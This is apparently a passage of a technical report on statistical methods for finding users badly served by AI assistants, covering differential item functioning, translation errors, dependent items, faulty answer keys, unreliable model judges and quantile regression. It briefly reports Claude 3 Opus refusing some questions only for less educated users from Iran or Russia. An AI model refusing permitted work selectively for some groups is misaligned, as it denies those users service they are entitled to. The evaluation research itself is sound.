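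The 0.34 shift is smaller than the standard error of one user's 20-item score, about 0.45. But measurement error varies between users and averages out over a large group, while the DIF lowers every score in group B. This has a large effect on the lower tail. If latent scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, then, ignoring measurement error, a shift of 0.34 would put about 27% of group B below the cutoff for the lowest tenth of group A.

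Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. If three of the six items were 1.14 logits harder for group B and the other three 1.14 logits easier, group B's estimated score would not change. But the assistant would succeed on the harder three only 24% of the time for group B, compared with 50% for group A. Neither the average nor the latent score would show that members of group B who mostly make requests like those three are badly served.

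Small shifts in the same direction can also add up, as Wallin and Huang note. If all 20 items were 0.3 logits harder for group B, the group's score would fall by 0.3 logits, even though no single shift would be distinguishable from chance with 100 respondents. Anchors taken from the same test would not reveal the problem, because they would have shifted too.

### Why a uniform drop has two explanations

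Suppose a model has a 73% chance of success on an English question and a 50% chance on its Swahili version, a drop of 1 logit, and that all the other questions show the same drop. The Swahili versions may each be 1 logit harder, perhaps because the translation is clumsy, or the model's ability may be 1 logit lower in Swahili. The difference between ability and difficulty is the same in both cases, so both explanations predict the same results on every question, and more results of the same kind can't show which is correct.

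A single anchor with no DIF would be enough to distinguish lower ability from harder items. If the evaluator knew that one Swahili question was exactly as hard as its English original, any drop on that question would have to come from lower ability. But a wrong anchor produces wrong results without any warning. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items, two of which are easier for one group. The table shows the shifts in difficulty for that group, where a negative number means the item is easier.

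| Item | True shift | Estimated shift with item 5 as the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0 |

With item 5 as the anchor, the three items that did not shift seem harder for the group, and the group's average latent score seems 0.8 logits higher than it is. This version fits the data as well as the correct one.

When evaluators don't know which items to trust, they often use purification, which starts with all the items as anchors, drops those that show DIF, and repeats until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang caution that the final set may still be wrong, because each round relies on the anchors left by the previous one.

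Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, propose choosing the zero point that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. In the one-parameter model, this sets the median shift to zero. The method works whenever more than half the items have no DIF, as with the five items above, three of which have a shift of zero. It can also work with fewer if the remaining shifts are balanced between harder and easier. If most items shift in the same direction, the method counts part of the DIF as a difference in ability. Wallin and Huang list this case among the field's unresolved problems. It is also a likely case for a badly served group, since most requests in a dialect may be harder for an assistant that handles that dialect poorly.

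Dhar and colleagues' choice of anchors has a similar weakness. They chose items with stable difficulty ranks, but the ranks would stay the same even if every question became 1 logit harder in Swahili. Their method would then count the whole drop in scores as lower ability. It can show that some questions shift more than others, but not that the anchors stay equally hard.

Evidence from outside the response matrix can help an evaluator choose anchors. The evaluator could give both versions of each question to people fluent in both languages and anchor on the questions they find equally hard. The evaluator could also anchor on sums written only in digits, which need no translation. If a model understands Swahili poorly, anchoring on sums in digits will make the Swahili word problems look harder, while anchoring on word problems will make the model look less able in Swahili. The evaluator therefore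 has to decide whether understanding Swahili is part of the ability the test should measure.

### Questions that change in translation

Dhar and colleagues tested 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models in seven languages on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. All were open-weight models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Excluding the anchors, which were the most stable quarter of the items, an average of 48.3% of MGSM items and 31.8% of MMLU items shifted significantly relative to English. If none of the anchors shifted, the figures for all items would be about 36% and 24%.

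The MGSM figure ranged from 34% to 63% across languages, with Swahili and Telugu highest. On MMLU, Swahili differed greatly from the rest.

| Language | Tested MMLU items with a significant shift | Average size of shift, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.05 |
| French | 22% | 1.12 |
| German | 25% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.67 |

Without Swahili, the average share of tested MMLU items with differential item functioning (DIF) would be 24%. In Swahili, about half of all items shifted even if every anchor item was stable, so the condition that most items have no DIF may not hold for the language with the largest problem.

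The sizes in the table ignore direction and include all tested items, whether their shift was significant or not. They are partly noise, because random errors don't cancel once their signs are removed. With about 100 models, noise alone would produce an average of roughly 0.25 logits for items of medium difficulty, and more for very easy or very hard ones. This is too little to explain most of the shifts. The sizes also don't show how much the shifts changed each language's overall score, because that depends on how many items became harder and how many became easier.

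Difficulty was more stable across languages than discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. Dhar and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the items identically and values near 0 mean chance agreement. In the two-parameter model, agreement on MGSM was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Noisy estimates would also lower agreement, so they split the models in half and estimated discrimination separately in each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average within a language but only 0.10 between languages. Noise therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and the questions that discriminate best in English often differ from those that discriminate best in Japanese.

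Whether items measure the same thing in every language matters to anyone who shortens a benchmark in one language and reuses the selection in another. Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the MMLU items that were most informative in one language, then checked whether models left out of the fitting ranked the same way on those items as on the full benchmark in a second language. The median rank correlation was 0.88 when they selected items with the one-parameter model, 0.78 with two parameters and 0.73 with three. Selecting by average accuracy, with no item response model, also gave 0.88.

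A significant shift does not show its cause, which may be a defective translation. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found errors in MGSM's translations. One English question asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while the German version asks how many are. In another question, an orange that costs 5 less than a watermelon was translated as one that costs five times less. A model that understands German perfectly will be marked wrong on these questions.

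Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and fixed the program that extracts answers, which had misread numbers written in the French style, such as 2.000 for two thousand. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 97.6% to 99.6% in English and from 80.0% to 98.4% in French, so the gap fell from 17.6 percentage points to 1.2. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the gap between English and Swahili fell only from 13.2 points to 12.0.

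Some of the same translation errors probably affect Dhar and colleagues' MGSM results. But they tested only small models, such as Gemma 3 12B, so the models' own weakness in some languages probably contributed too. The study does not separate the two causes, and its findings may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

Translation errors appear to matter on other benchmarks too. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined machine translations of five benchmarks into European languages. In a French version of an MMLU question about morality, "wrong" was translated as "faux" (false), which turned a moral judgement into a factual one. A Slovenian mathematics problem had metres in place of feet, which invalidated the calculation. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage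 points, after controlling for whether models could answer the English original and for faults already in it. The errors changed the ranking of systems much less than their absolute scores. A company choosing between assistants could perhaps ignore them, but an evaluator who wants to know how badly the worst-served users fare needs accurate absolute scores.

### Model families as groups

DIF can also occur between kinds of models. *Position* observes that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. More training on legal questions would raise a model's average score without making it more generally intelligent, so the benchmark may not measure the same thing in differently trained models.

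Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined whether close results between models from different families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) depend on items with DIF. Differences between families in several abilities can look like DIF if the evaluator adjusts for only one, so they first adjusted for many dimensions of ability, up to 128 on some benchmarks.

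They split the accounts that had uploaded the models into two halves. In one half, they found the items with the least remaining DIF between families and kept 50% of them, preserving the benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty. They used those items to score the models in the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. This kept a model's own results from influencing the choice of items used to score it. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same length and mix.

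The rankings on the low-DIF items agreed closely with those on the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. Reversals were more common among pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other, and the table shows the percentage of these pairs that reversed. The last column gives the excess over random items when Zheng and Yang used a different statistical method to adjust for ability.

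| Benchmark | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Excess, in points | Excess with the other method, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing the items with the most DIF reversed the order of 30.9% to 47.1% of near-tied pairs, well above the rate when random items were removed. On WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, the rate was not clearly higher than for random removal.

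Differences between families account for only part of the effect. Near-tied models from the same family also reversed more often on low-DIF items than on random ones, by about 10 percentage points on the same four benchmarks. For models from different families, the gap was 7 to 18 points larger. The effects were smaller under the second adjustment, which suggests that how much DIF an evaluator finds depends partly on how they estimate ability.

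Zheng and Yang could not identify what the high-DIF items had in common. Two language models labelled 250 of them and 250 comparison items for ten kinds of content, without being told which were which. No kind was reliably more common among the high-DIF items. No family benefited consistently across benchmarks.

The groups in this study are families of models, so it provides no evidence about users, but it does suggest a risk for the combined method. Small differences determine whether users near the boundary fall in the lowest tenth, so changing the items could move many users across it even if the overall order hardly changed. Evaluators can check this by repeating the analysis on different selections of items and counting how many users stay in the lowest tenth.

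### Whether to remove shifted items

In human testing, the groups are groups of test-takers, and DIF is a nuisance. If a mathematics question about cricket is harder for pupils who have never seen the game, it partly measures familiarity with cricket. Chen and colleagues describe how testing agencies use DIF analysis to find a small number of such questions, which experts review and then revise or remove.

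In AI testing, the assistant takes the test, and the user's group is usually part of the prompt. An item is harder for a group if the assistant does worse on it when the user is from that group, which may be the failure the evaluator is looking for. For instance, a DIF test could flag the questions that Claude 3 Opus refused only for less educated users from Iran or Russia. Purification would then drop those questions, and the score would no longer reflect refusals that these users still receive.

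The same happens in the 20-item example. Removing the six shifted items raises group B's score by 0.34 logits and closes the gap with group A. The assistant still succeeds on those six requests 24% of the time for group B and 50% for group A.

The case for removing an item is strongest when its wording no longer matches the intended question. German speakers who want to know how many girls are not in the scouts will ask that, not the mistranslated question. Keeping the faulty version would count the translator's mistake against the assistant and could lead a developer to look for a weakness in German that does not exist. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing questions that shift. Retranslation is usually better, since removal can leave a topic uncovered. Zheng and Yang state that their results do not justify removing items.

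Repairing items is also risky if the models' results decide when an item is fixed. When most strong models failed a question, Peter and colleagues retranslated it and checked that the relevant facts were still there. If models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded the question. This finds many errors quickly, but it could also replace a faithful translation that models find hard with an easier one. It also misses errors that models can work around. One translation had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models guessed the intended meaning, so they found the mistake only by reading the question. A bilingual reviewer who does not know how the models performed would avoid both problems but cost more.

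If the wording is sound and real users make such requests, the item should stay. The evaluator then has to choose whether to give it the same difficulty in both groups or a separate difficulty in each. Using the same difficulty lets the assistant's failures on the item lower group B's scores, which is appropriate if the score should reflect the service users receive. With separate difficulties, the item still helps compare users within group B and find the worst served among them, but it no longer affects the gap between the groups, much as if it had been deleted.

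The evaluator should report the shifted items separately instead of combining them with the others in one number. In the example, the evaluator would report that the groups have equal latent scores on 14 items, and that the assistant succeeds half as often for group B as for group A on the other six. The evaluator should also describe what the six requests have in common, if anything. A developer could then see that the assistant needs to get better at handling, say, addresses in one dialect, rather than at serving everyone who speaks it in general.

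Using fewer items makes latent scores less precise. The standard error is about 0.45 logits with all 20 items, 0.53 with 14 well-matched items, and 0.82 with six. Six items are too few to identify which individual users are badly served, but the group's pass rate on them can still be precise if the group is large.

For finding badly served users, reporting shifted items separately seems the best default, with removal only for items that a reviewer has found defective and cannot repair. The evaluator can then run the quantile regression with and without the shifted items. If group B's 0.10 quantile is low only when they are included, the failures are concentrated in those items. If it is low in both cases, the assistant also serves the group's worst-off users badly on the anchors. Wallin and Huang similarly recommend comparing results across different sets of anchors and reporting any disagreement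 instead of choosing the set that fits best.

Some experiments can avoid translation by changing only the user's name or biography and keeping the request word for word the same. A lower success rate then cannot come from a badly translated item. If the success rate drops uniformly across items, the evaluator still cannot tell how much of the drop comes from harder items and how much from lower ability. The evaluator does not need to know this, because the difference in success rates already shows how much worse the assistant performs for that user.

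## Dependent items, wrong answer keys and unreliable judges

Latent scores can be wrong even if every item is equally hard for every group. Item response models also assume that results on different items are independent at a given latent score (local independence) and that the marking is correct. AI tests often break both assumptions.

### Items that fail together

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which scores language models with a two-parameter model, assumes local independence. But test writers often ask ten questions about one passage, or fill one template with ten sets of names and numbers. An assistant that misreads the passage may fail all ten.

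Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. For 200 items in 20 clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 200 items carry as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times the model's estimate.

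Writing more items from the same templates hardly helps. With 100 items from each of the 20 templates, the 2,000 items would be equivalent to 96 independent ones, and adding more from these templates could never raise that number above 100. The original 200 items would be equivalent to 167 independent ones if they came from 100 templates, two from each.

A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, treating questions about the same passage, or translations of the same problem, as a cluster. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on the reading test DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. The last column below is each benchmark's number of questions divided by the square of this ratio. The table also includes *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial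 maintenance benchmark with many questions generated from each of its rules.

| Benchmark | Questions | What questions in a cluster share | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | A passage | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | A problem, in ten languages | 710 |
| DROP | 9,622 | A passage | 1,030 |
| DiagnosticIQ | 5,180 | A maintenance rule | 130 |

On DiagnosticIQ, confidence intervals calculated by rule were 3.2 times as wide as those calculated by question. No two of the four closest leading models differed significantly when compared by rule.

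These figures describe plain averages and probably overstate the problem for an item response model. If every AI system finds a rule hard, all of them will tend to miss questions about it, but the questions' difficulty estimates already account for that. Local independence fails only when some systems do better or worse on the rule than their latent scores and the questions' difficulties predict.

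The usual check for local independence is a statistic called Q3. The evaluator subtracts the predicted probability of success from each actual result, then correlates these differences for every pair of items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports Q3 for five benchmarks, each with more than 3,400 models. The average Q3 ranged from 0.002 to 0.011, and only 0.2% to 2.1% of pairs exceeded 0.20 after a standard adjustment. The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well and that shared templates or topics probably explain the exceptions.

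That conclusion may be too optimistic, because a low average correlation can hide a large loss of information. In the 200-item example, only 900 of the 19,900 pairs share a cluster. If the other pairs are uncorrelated, the average correlation is 0.009, yet the test has lost almost two-thirds of its information. An evaluator who knows which items share a template should therefore average Q3 within templates.

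### How dependence changes the lower tail

The extra noise from dependent items spreads out users' estimated scores, so the worst-served users look worse off than they are. Suppose each user's assistant answers 25 well-matched items, five on each of five passages, and items on the same passage have a residual correlation of 0.2. The standard error of each user's score is then 0.54 logits, up from 0.40 with independent items. If users' true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true 0.10 quantile is 0.64 logits below the average. The 0.10 quantile of the estimated scores would be 0.82 below with independent items and is 0.94 below with the clustered items. An evaluator who corrected for measurement error but assumed independent items would still estimate it at 0.79 below.

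Dependence also biases the items' estimated discriminations, according to *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages*. Answers to questions on one passage correlate partly because a respondent either understood the passage or didn't, and the two-parameter model can treat this correlation as high discrimination. The model then gives the passage extra weight, which lowers the scores of users whose assistant misread it.

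Dependence between items is more likely to hide failures when they are rare. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that safety benchmarks often contain families of prompts built from one template or paraphrased from one another. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 independent prompts. If the prompts came in 52 families of ten that always failed together, the chance would be 59%. With prompts this closely related, a clean result for one group of users is weak evidence that the model is safe for that group.

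Users can be clustered too, for instance if an evaluator recruits ten people from each of 20 workplaces. This reduces the effective sample size by an amount that depends on the quantile. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that when estimating a cutoff, ρ must be the correlation between whether one member of a cluster falls below it and whether another does, which can differ from the correlation between their scores. In one collection of documents, 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent rows at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile. If scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.2 within workplaces, the 200 users are equivalent to about 71 independent users for estimating the mean but 116 for the 0.10 quantile. Clustering can also reduce the effective sample size more in the tail than at the mean. Noonan constructs pairs whose scores are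 uncorrelated but who land in the lowest tenth together five times as often as chance would predict.

### Repairs for dependent items

One repair is to treat all the questions on a passage as a single graded item, scored for example 7 out of 10, as *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* describes. This loses the detail of which questions failed. The alternative is to keep the questions separate and add a term for each respondent on each passage:

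log-odds of success = a(θ − b + γ)

The new term γ is how much better or worse the respondent does on this passage than its latent score predicts. A strongly negative γ for many users of one dialect would identify the kind of text that the assistant misreads for them.

Both repairs require the evaluator to know the clusters. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) offers a way to look for them. It extends the one-parameter model by placing language models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item affects the model's chance of success. Items that end up close together may share a cause of failure.

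An evaluator who needs only an average for each group can instead use clustered standard errors, as Miller does, but these tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. The example with 20 templates falls in this range. For small tests, *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* favours a Bayesian model of the clusters.

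### Sensitivity to wording

Test theory usually treats departures from a respondent's ability as random errors that average out. In *Position*, the paper calling for an explicit theory of capability, Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption. They propose a fuller account of a score:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

A benchmark's questions usually all come from the same people or the same process, so they share a style. If that style suits a model, the wording helps it on many items, and averaging over items does not remove the effect.

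To measure the effect, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open-weight models on eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and picking the word that rhymes. They reworded each question 20 ways and compared each model's average accuracy on the rewordings with its accuracy on the original wording. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On the rhyming task, Llama 3B scored lower on the original wording than on the rewordings, while Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B scored higher. On a task about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower on average across the rewordings.

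A preliminary test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with five rewordings, found smaller differences, about 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Neither test covers the leading models of 2026, which may be less sensitive to rewording.

Prompt wording can make the lower tail look shorter or longer than it is. If all users' rows contain the same carefully written prompts, the test misses failures caused by how some people write. If each user supplies only a few prompts, one unlucky phrase can put someone in the lowest tenth. Testing several rewordings of each prompt in the user's own style would show whether the assistant misunderstood one phrase or regularly misunderstands that style.

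For uncertainty in average accuracy, Jo and Wilson propose a clustered bootstrap:

1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average each drawn item's score over all its rewordings.
3. Average the results over the drawn items.
4. Repeat many times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval.

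This procedure keeps the rewordings of an item together, so 20 rewordings do not count as 20 items, but it treats different items as independent. For the test with 20 templates, the evaluator should therefore draw whole templates in step 1.

The same experiment illustrates why Jo and Wilson treat a latent score and average accuracy as different quantities. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, but its latent score was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. The scores are rough because there were only seven models, but the distinction doesn't depend on how much data there is. The lowest tenth of users on one measure may therefore differ from the lowest tenth on the other, so the evaluator has to say which measure a report uses.

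### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a respondent that knows the right answer fails the item. Strong respondents are then more likely to fail than weak ones, which the usual models don't allow.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use this reversal to find faulty items. They collected results from 114 models on 20,986 items in seven benchmarks, some testing factual knowledge and others whether models can pick the best of several responses. They estimated the models' abilities from items that behaved normally, then fitted two curves to each item. Under the first curve, an extremely able model will match the answer key, and under the second it never will. They flag the item if the second curve fits better.

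The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were wrong or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, excluding items with no single best answer. In one benchmark, the preferred answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Land and Bikel trace the errors to three main sources. Some benchmarks choose the preferred answer by a mechanical rule, such as whether it satisfies a format, even if the other answer is better. Others copy mistakes from older benchmarks. Some questions also have duplicate options or several defensible answers.

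The detection figures are probably somewhat too high. The method flags items where strong models disagree with the key, and GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. A mistake shared by strong models could therefore both trigger a flag and confirm it. Two much simpler checks did nearly as well. Ranking items by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, and ranking them by how weakly success on the item correlated with success on the rest of the test gave 88%. An evaluator with a modest response matrix can start with the correlation, which *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* also recommends as a warning sign.

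Wrong answer keys that affect all groups equally make the gap between the worst-served users and most others look smaller than it is. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of four-option questions correctly for most users and 60% for the worst served. If 10% of the keys are wrong, and wrong answers fall evenly on the other three options, the measured rates are about 86% and 55%. The gap shrinks from 35 points to about 30. Wrong keys in only one group's version of the test lower only that group's scores, as MGSM's faulty translations did.

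Someone who knows the subject should review each statistically flagged item, since strong models can also fail a hard item with a correct answer key. The reviewer should also check items on which every model disagrees with the key. Land and Bikel examined these separately, because their main method can only rank items that some models pass and others fail.

### Unreliable judges

Many AI tests have no answer key, and a language model rates the responses instead. Choi and colleagues tested seven such judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, conversations and images. Each judge rated the same material with its original instructions and with three versions of those instructions that added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. The researchers fitted a graded response model with the four versions as items and the quality of the rated material as the latent score.

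Choi and colleagues measured prompt consistency and marginal reliability. Prompt consistency is how much the spread of latent scores within each rating changes between the four versions, and a variation below 10% is acceptable. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the estimated scores that reflects real differences in quality, and it should be at least 0.7. No judge met both standards on every criterion. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o varied by 6% and GPT-4o mini by 60%. For all seven judges, ratings of whether a conversation was understandable had a reliability of only 0.34 to 0.53. More detailed instructions generally improved consistency but did little for reliability. Using a five-point scale instead of a three-point one raised reliability more.

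An unreliable judge adds noise, which lengthens the lower tail in every group. Repeating the rating with the same judge removes little of this noise. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same response by one judge gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes.

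A judge that errs more often on one dialect or language does more harm, since it can create a weak group that doesn't exist. Suppose an assistant gives good answers 90% of the time to both groups A and B. The judge passes 10% of bad answers in both groups, but it wrongly fails 5% of good answers in group A and 20% in group B, perhaps because it reads group B's language poorly. The measured success rates are then:

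Group A: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 86.5%

Group B: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 73%

The false gap is about 0.86 logits, and adding users does not reduce it. The lower tail is even more misleading. If each user has 25 answers and the errors are independent, the judge marks at least eight answers as failed for 36% of group B's users and 1.4% of group A's.

The opposite error, passing bad answers, hides a real problem. If the assistant gave good answers to only 60% of group B's requests, but the judge passed 95% of the good answers and half of the bad ones, the measured rate would be 77%.

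Choi and colleagues' measures of consistency would not detect either bias, because a judge can be equally wrong under all four versions of its instructions. The evaluator needs people fluent in each language or dialect to rate a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's ratings. From this sample, the evaluator can estimate the judge's two error rates in each group and correct the group's success rate:

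true rate = (measured rate − share of bad answers passed) / (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

For group B this gives (0.73 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 90%. With about 100 good answers per group, the evaluator could estimate an error rate of 20% with a standard error of 4 points. The formula corrects a group's average but does not identify the users whose answers the judge marked wrongly. To study the lower tail, the evaluator should also have people re-mark the answers of the lowest-scoring users and, for comparison, those of a random sample of other users.

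### Contamination and repeated runs

Contamination means a model has seen test items in training, so it may answer them correctly without the ability they are meant to measure. Wrong answer keys can help detect it, since a model that matches a wrong key may have learned the key. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (one that scores other models' responses during training), agreed with wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It had learned from 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Its developers could also have tuned it too closely to benchmark results, and the responses alone don't show which explanation is right.

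Contamination can hide the lower tail, because memorised answers raise scores on requests that would otherwise fail. It can also exaggerate gaps between groups. If the leaked items are in English, scores may rise for English speakers but not for people who ask the same questions in Amharic. The best check is to add new, unpublished items in every language and see whether the gap changes. A sudden fall in an old item's difficulty is also a warning sign.

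Run-to-run variation also lengthens the lower tail. Repeating each item reduces this variation, but the evaluator must average each item's repeats before calculating a standard error, because answers to the same item are not independent. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. For estimating an overall rate, the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as about 407 independent ones.

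Miller calculates that if success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times reduces the variance by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Miller advises against removing the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 45% chance of answering correctly would then answer wrong every time. A user with several such questions would seem to get consistently bad service, although the assistant would answer almost half of them correctly at the normal setting.

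## How quantile regression describes the weakest cases

Quantile regression estimates how a chosen quantile of users' latent scores differs between groups and contexts. Suppose for now that the evaluator knows each user's latent score exactly, although in practice it is estimated with error.

### A loss function that yields a quantile

Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared distances between the scores and the fitted values. With no predictors, the best single value is the mean. Quantile regression uses the distances themselves and weights them differently on each side. For a quantile level τ, a score y and a candidate value q, the loss is:

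τ × (y − q) if the score is at or above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the score is below q

Statisticians call this the check function because its graph looks like a check mark. When τ is 0.5, distances above and below the candidate value count equally, and the best value is the median. When τ is 0.10, each logit of distance below the candidate counts nine times as much as a logit above it.

Suppose five users have latent scores of −2, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the evaluator wants the 0.25 quantile. The table gives the loss for several candidate values.

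| Candidate value | Loss from users below | Loss from users above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| −1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| 0 | 1.875 | 0.375 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.125 | 3.125 |

The total is lowest at −0.5. This is the 0.25 quantile, because it is the lowest score with at least a quarter of the users at or below it.

The method works because, at the quantile, raising the candidate slightly adds as much loss as it removes. Suppose there are 100 users and τ is 0.10. Raising the candidate by a small step adds 0.9 of a step to the total loss for each user below it and removes 0.1 for each user above it. If five users are below, this adds 4.5 steps and removes 9.5, so the candidate should go up. If 20 are below, it adds 18 and removes 8, so the candidate is already too high. If ten are below and 90 above, it adds 9 and removes 9, so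 the candidate is at the quantile. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the same result with calculus.

A quantile does not depend on how far below it the lowest scores lie. If the lowest of the five users' scores fell from −2 to −4, the mean would drop from −0.2 to −0.6, but the 0.25 quantile would stay at −0.5. A low quantile therefore shows where the tail begins, while an average over the tail also reflects how bad the service gets beyond that point.

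### Adding group and context

Bassett and Koenker showed that the same minimisation works when the fitted value depends on predictors. With one group variable and one context variable, the model is:

quantile of θ = β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × context + β₃ × group × context

Here group is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and context is 0 for a browser and 1 for a phone app. The last term is the interaction, which allows the gap between the groups to differ between contexts. Every coefficient can take a different value at each quantile level. Suppose the 0.10 quantiles are as follows:

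| | Browser | Phone app |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Group B | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Then β₀ is −0.6, the quantile for group A in the browser. β₁ is −0.2, the gap between the groups in the browser, and β₂ is −0.1, the difference between the app and the browser for group A. The interaction β₃ is −0.7, so the gap in the app is −0.2 − 0.7, or −0.9. If the evaluator left out the interaction, the model would fit a single gap to both contexts and understate the one in the app.

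In this example, the regression only reproduces the four quantiles in the table. Koenker points out that with two groups, the problem splits into finding the ordinary quantile of each. The regression does more when the evaluator adds a numerical predictor such as age and assumes that the quantile changes by the same amount with each year. As an alternative, Koenker describes calculating a quantile in each age band and fitting a line through the results.

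The coefficients have no simple formula, but linear programming can find them. It splits each user's distance from the fitted value into a part above and a part below, and minimises the weighted sum of these parts. Close to the chosen share of users then fall below their fitted values. With 300 users, four coefficients, no tied scores and a τ of 0.10, between 26 and 30 users will fall below.

### What a coefficient compares

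The gap of −0.9 in the app is the difference between the score that the lowest tenth of group B's app users fall below and the corresponding score for group A. It does not track any individual user. *Capital Structure in U.S., a Quantile Regression Approach with Macroeconomic Impacts* (2018), a study of company finance, warns that someone at a given quantile may not stay there when a predictor changes.

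Individual users' scores can change greatly between contexts even when the quantiles don't. Suppose five users have scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the browser, and the same five, in the same order, have scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 in the app. The two sets of scores are identical, so the coefficient for context is zero at every quantile. But the first user gained 4 logits by switching to the app, and the last user lost 4.

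An evaluator can read a coefficient as the change for a particular user only by assuming that users keep the same rank in both contexts, which Koenker calls rank invariance. An evaluator who has observed the same users in both contexts can avoid this assumption by subtracting each user's browser score from their app score and modeling the 0.10 quantile of the differences. This quantile shows at least how much the worst-affected tenth of users lose from the switch.

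### Equal means and unequal tails

Suppose latent scores are normally distributed in two groups and both have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.5 in group A and 1.2 in group B. A regression on the mean finds no gap. The quantiles are very different:

| Quantile | Group A | Group B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.82 | −1.97 | −1.15 |
| 0.10 | −0.64 | −1.54 | −0.90 |
| 0.25 | −0.34 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
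| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
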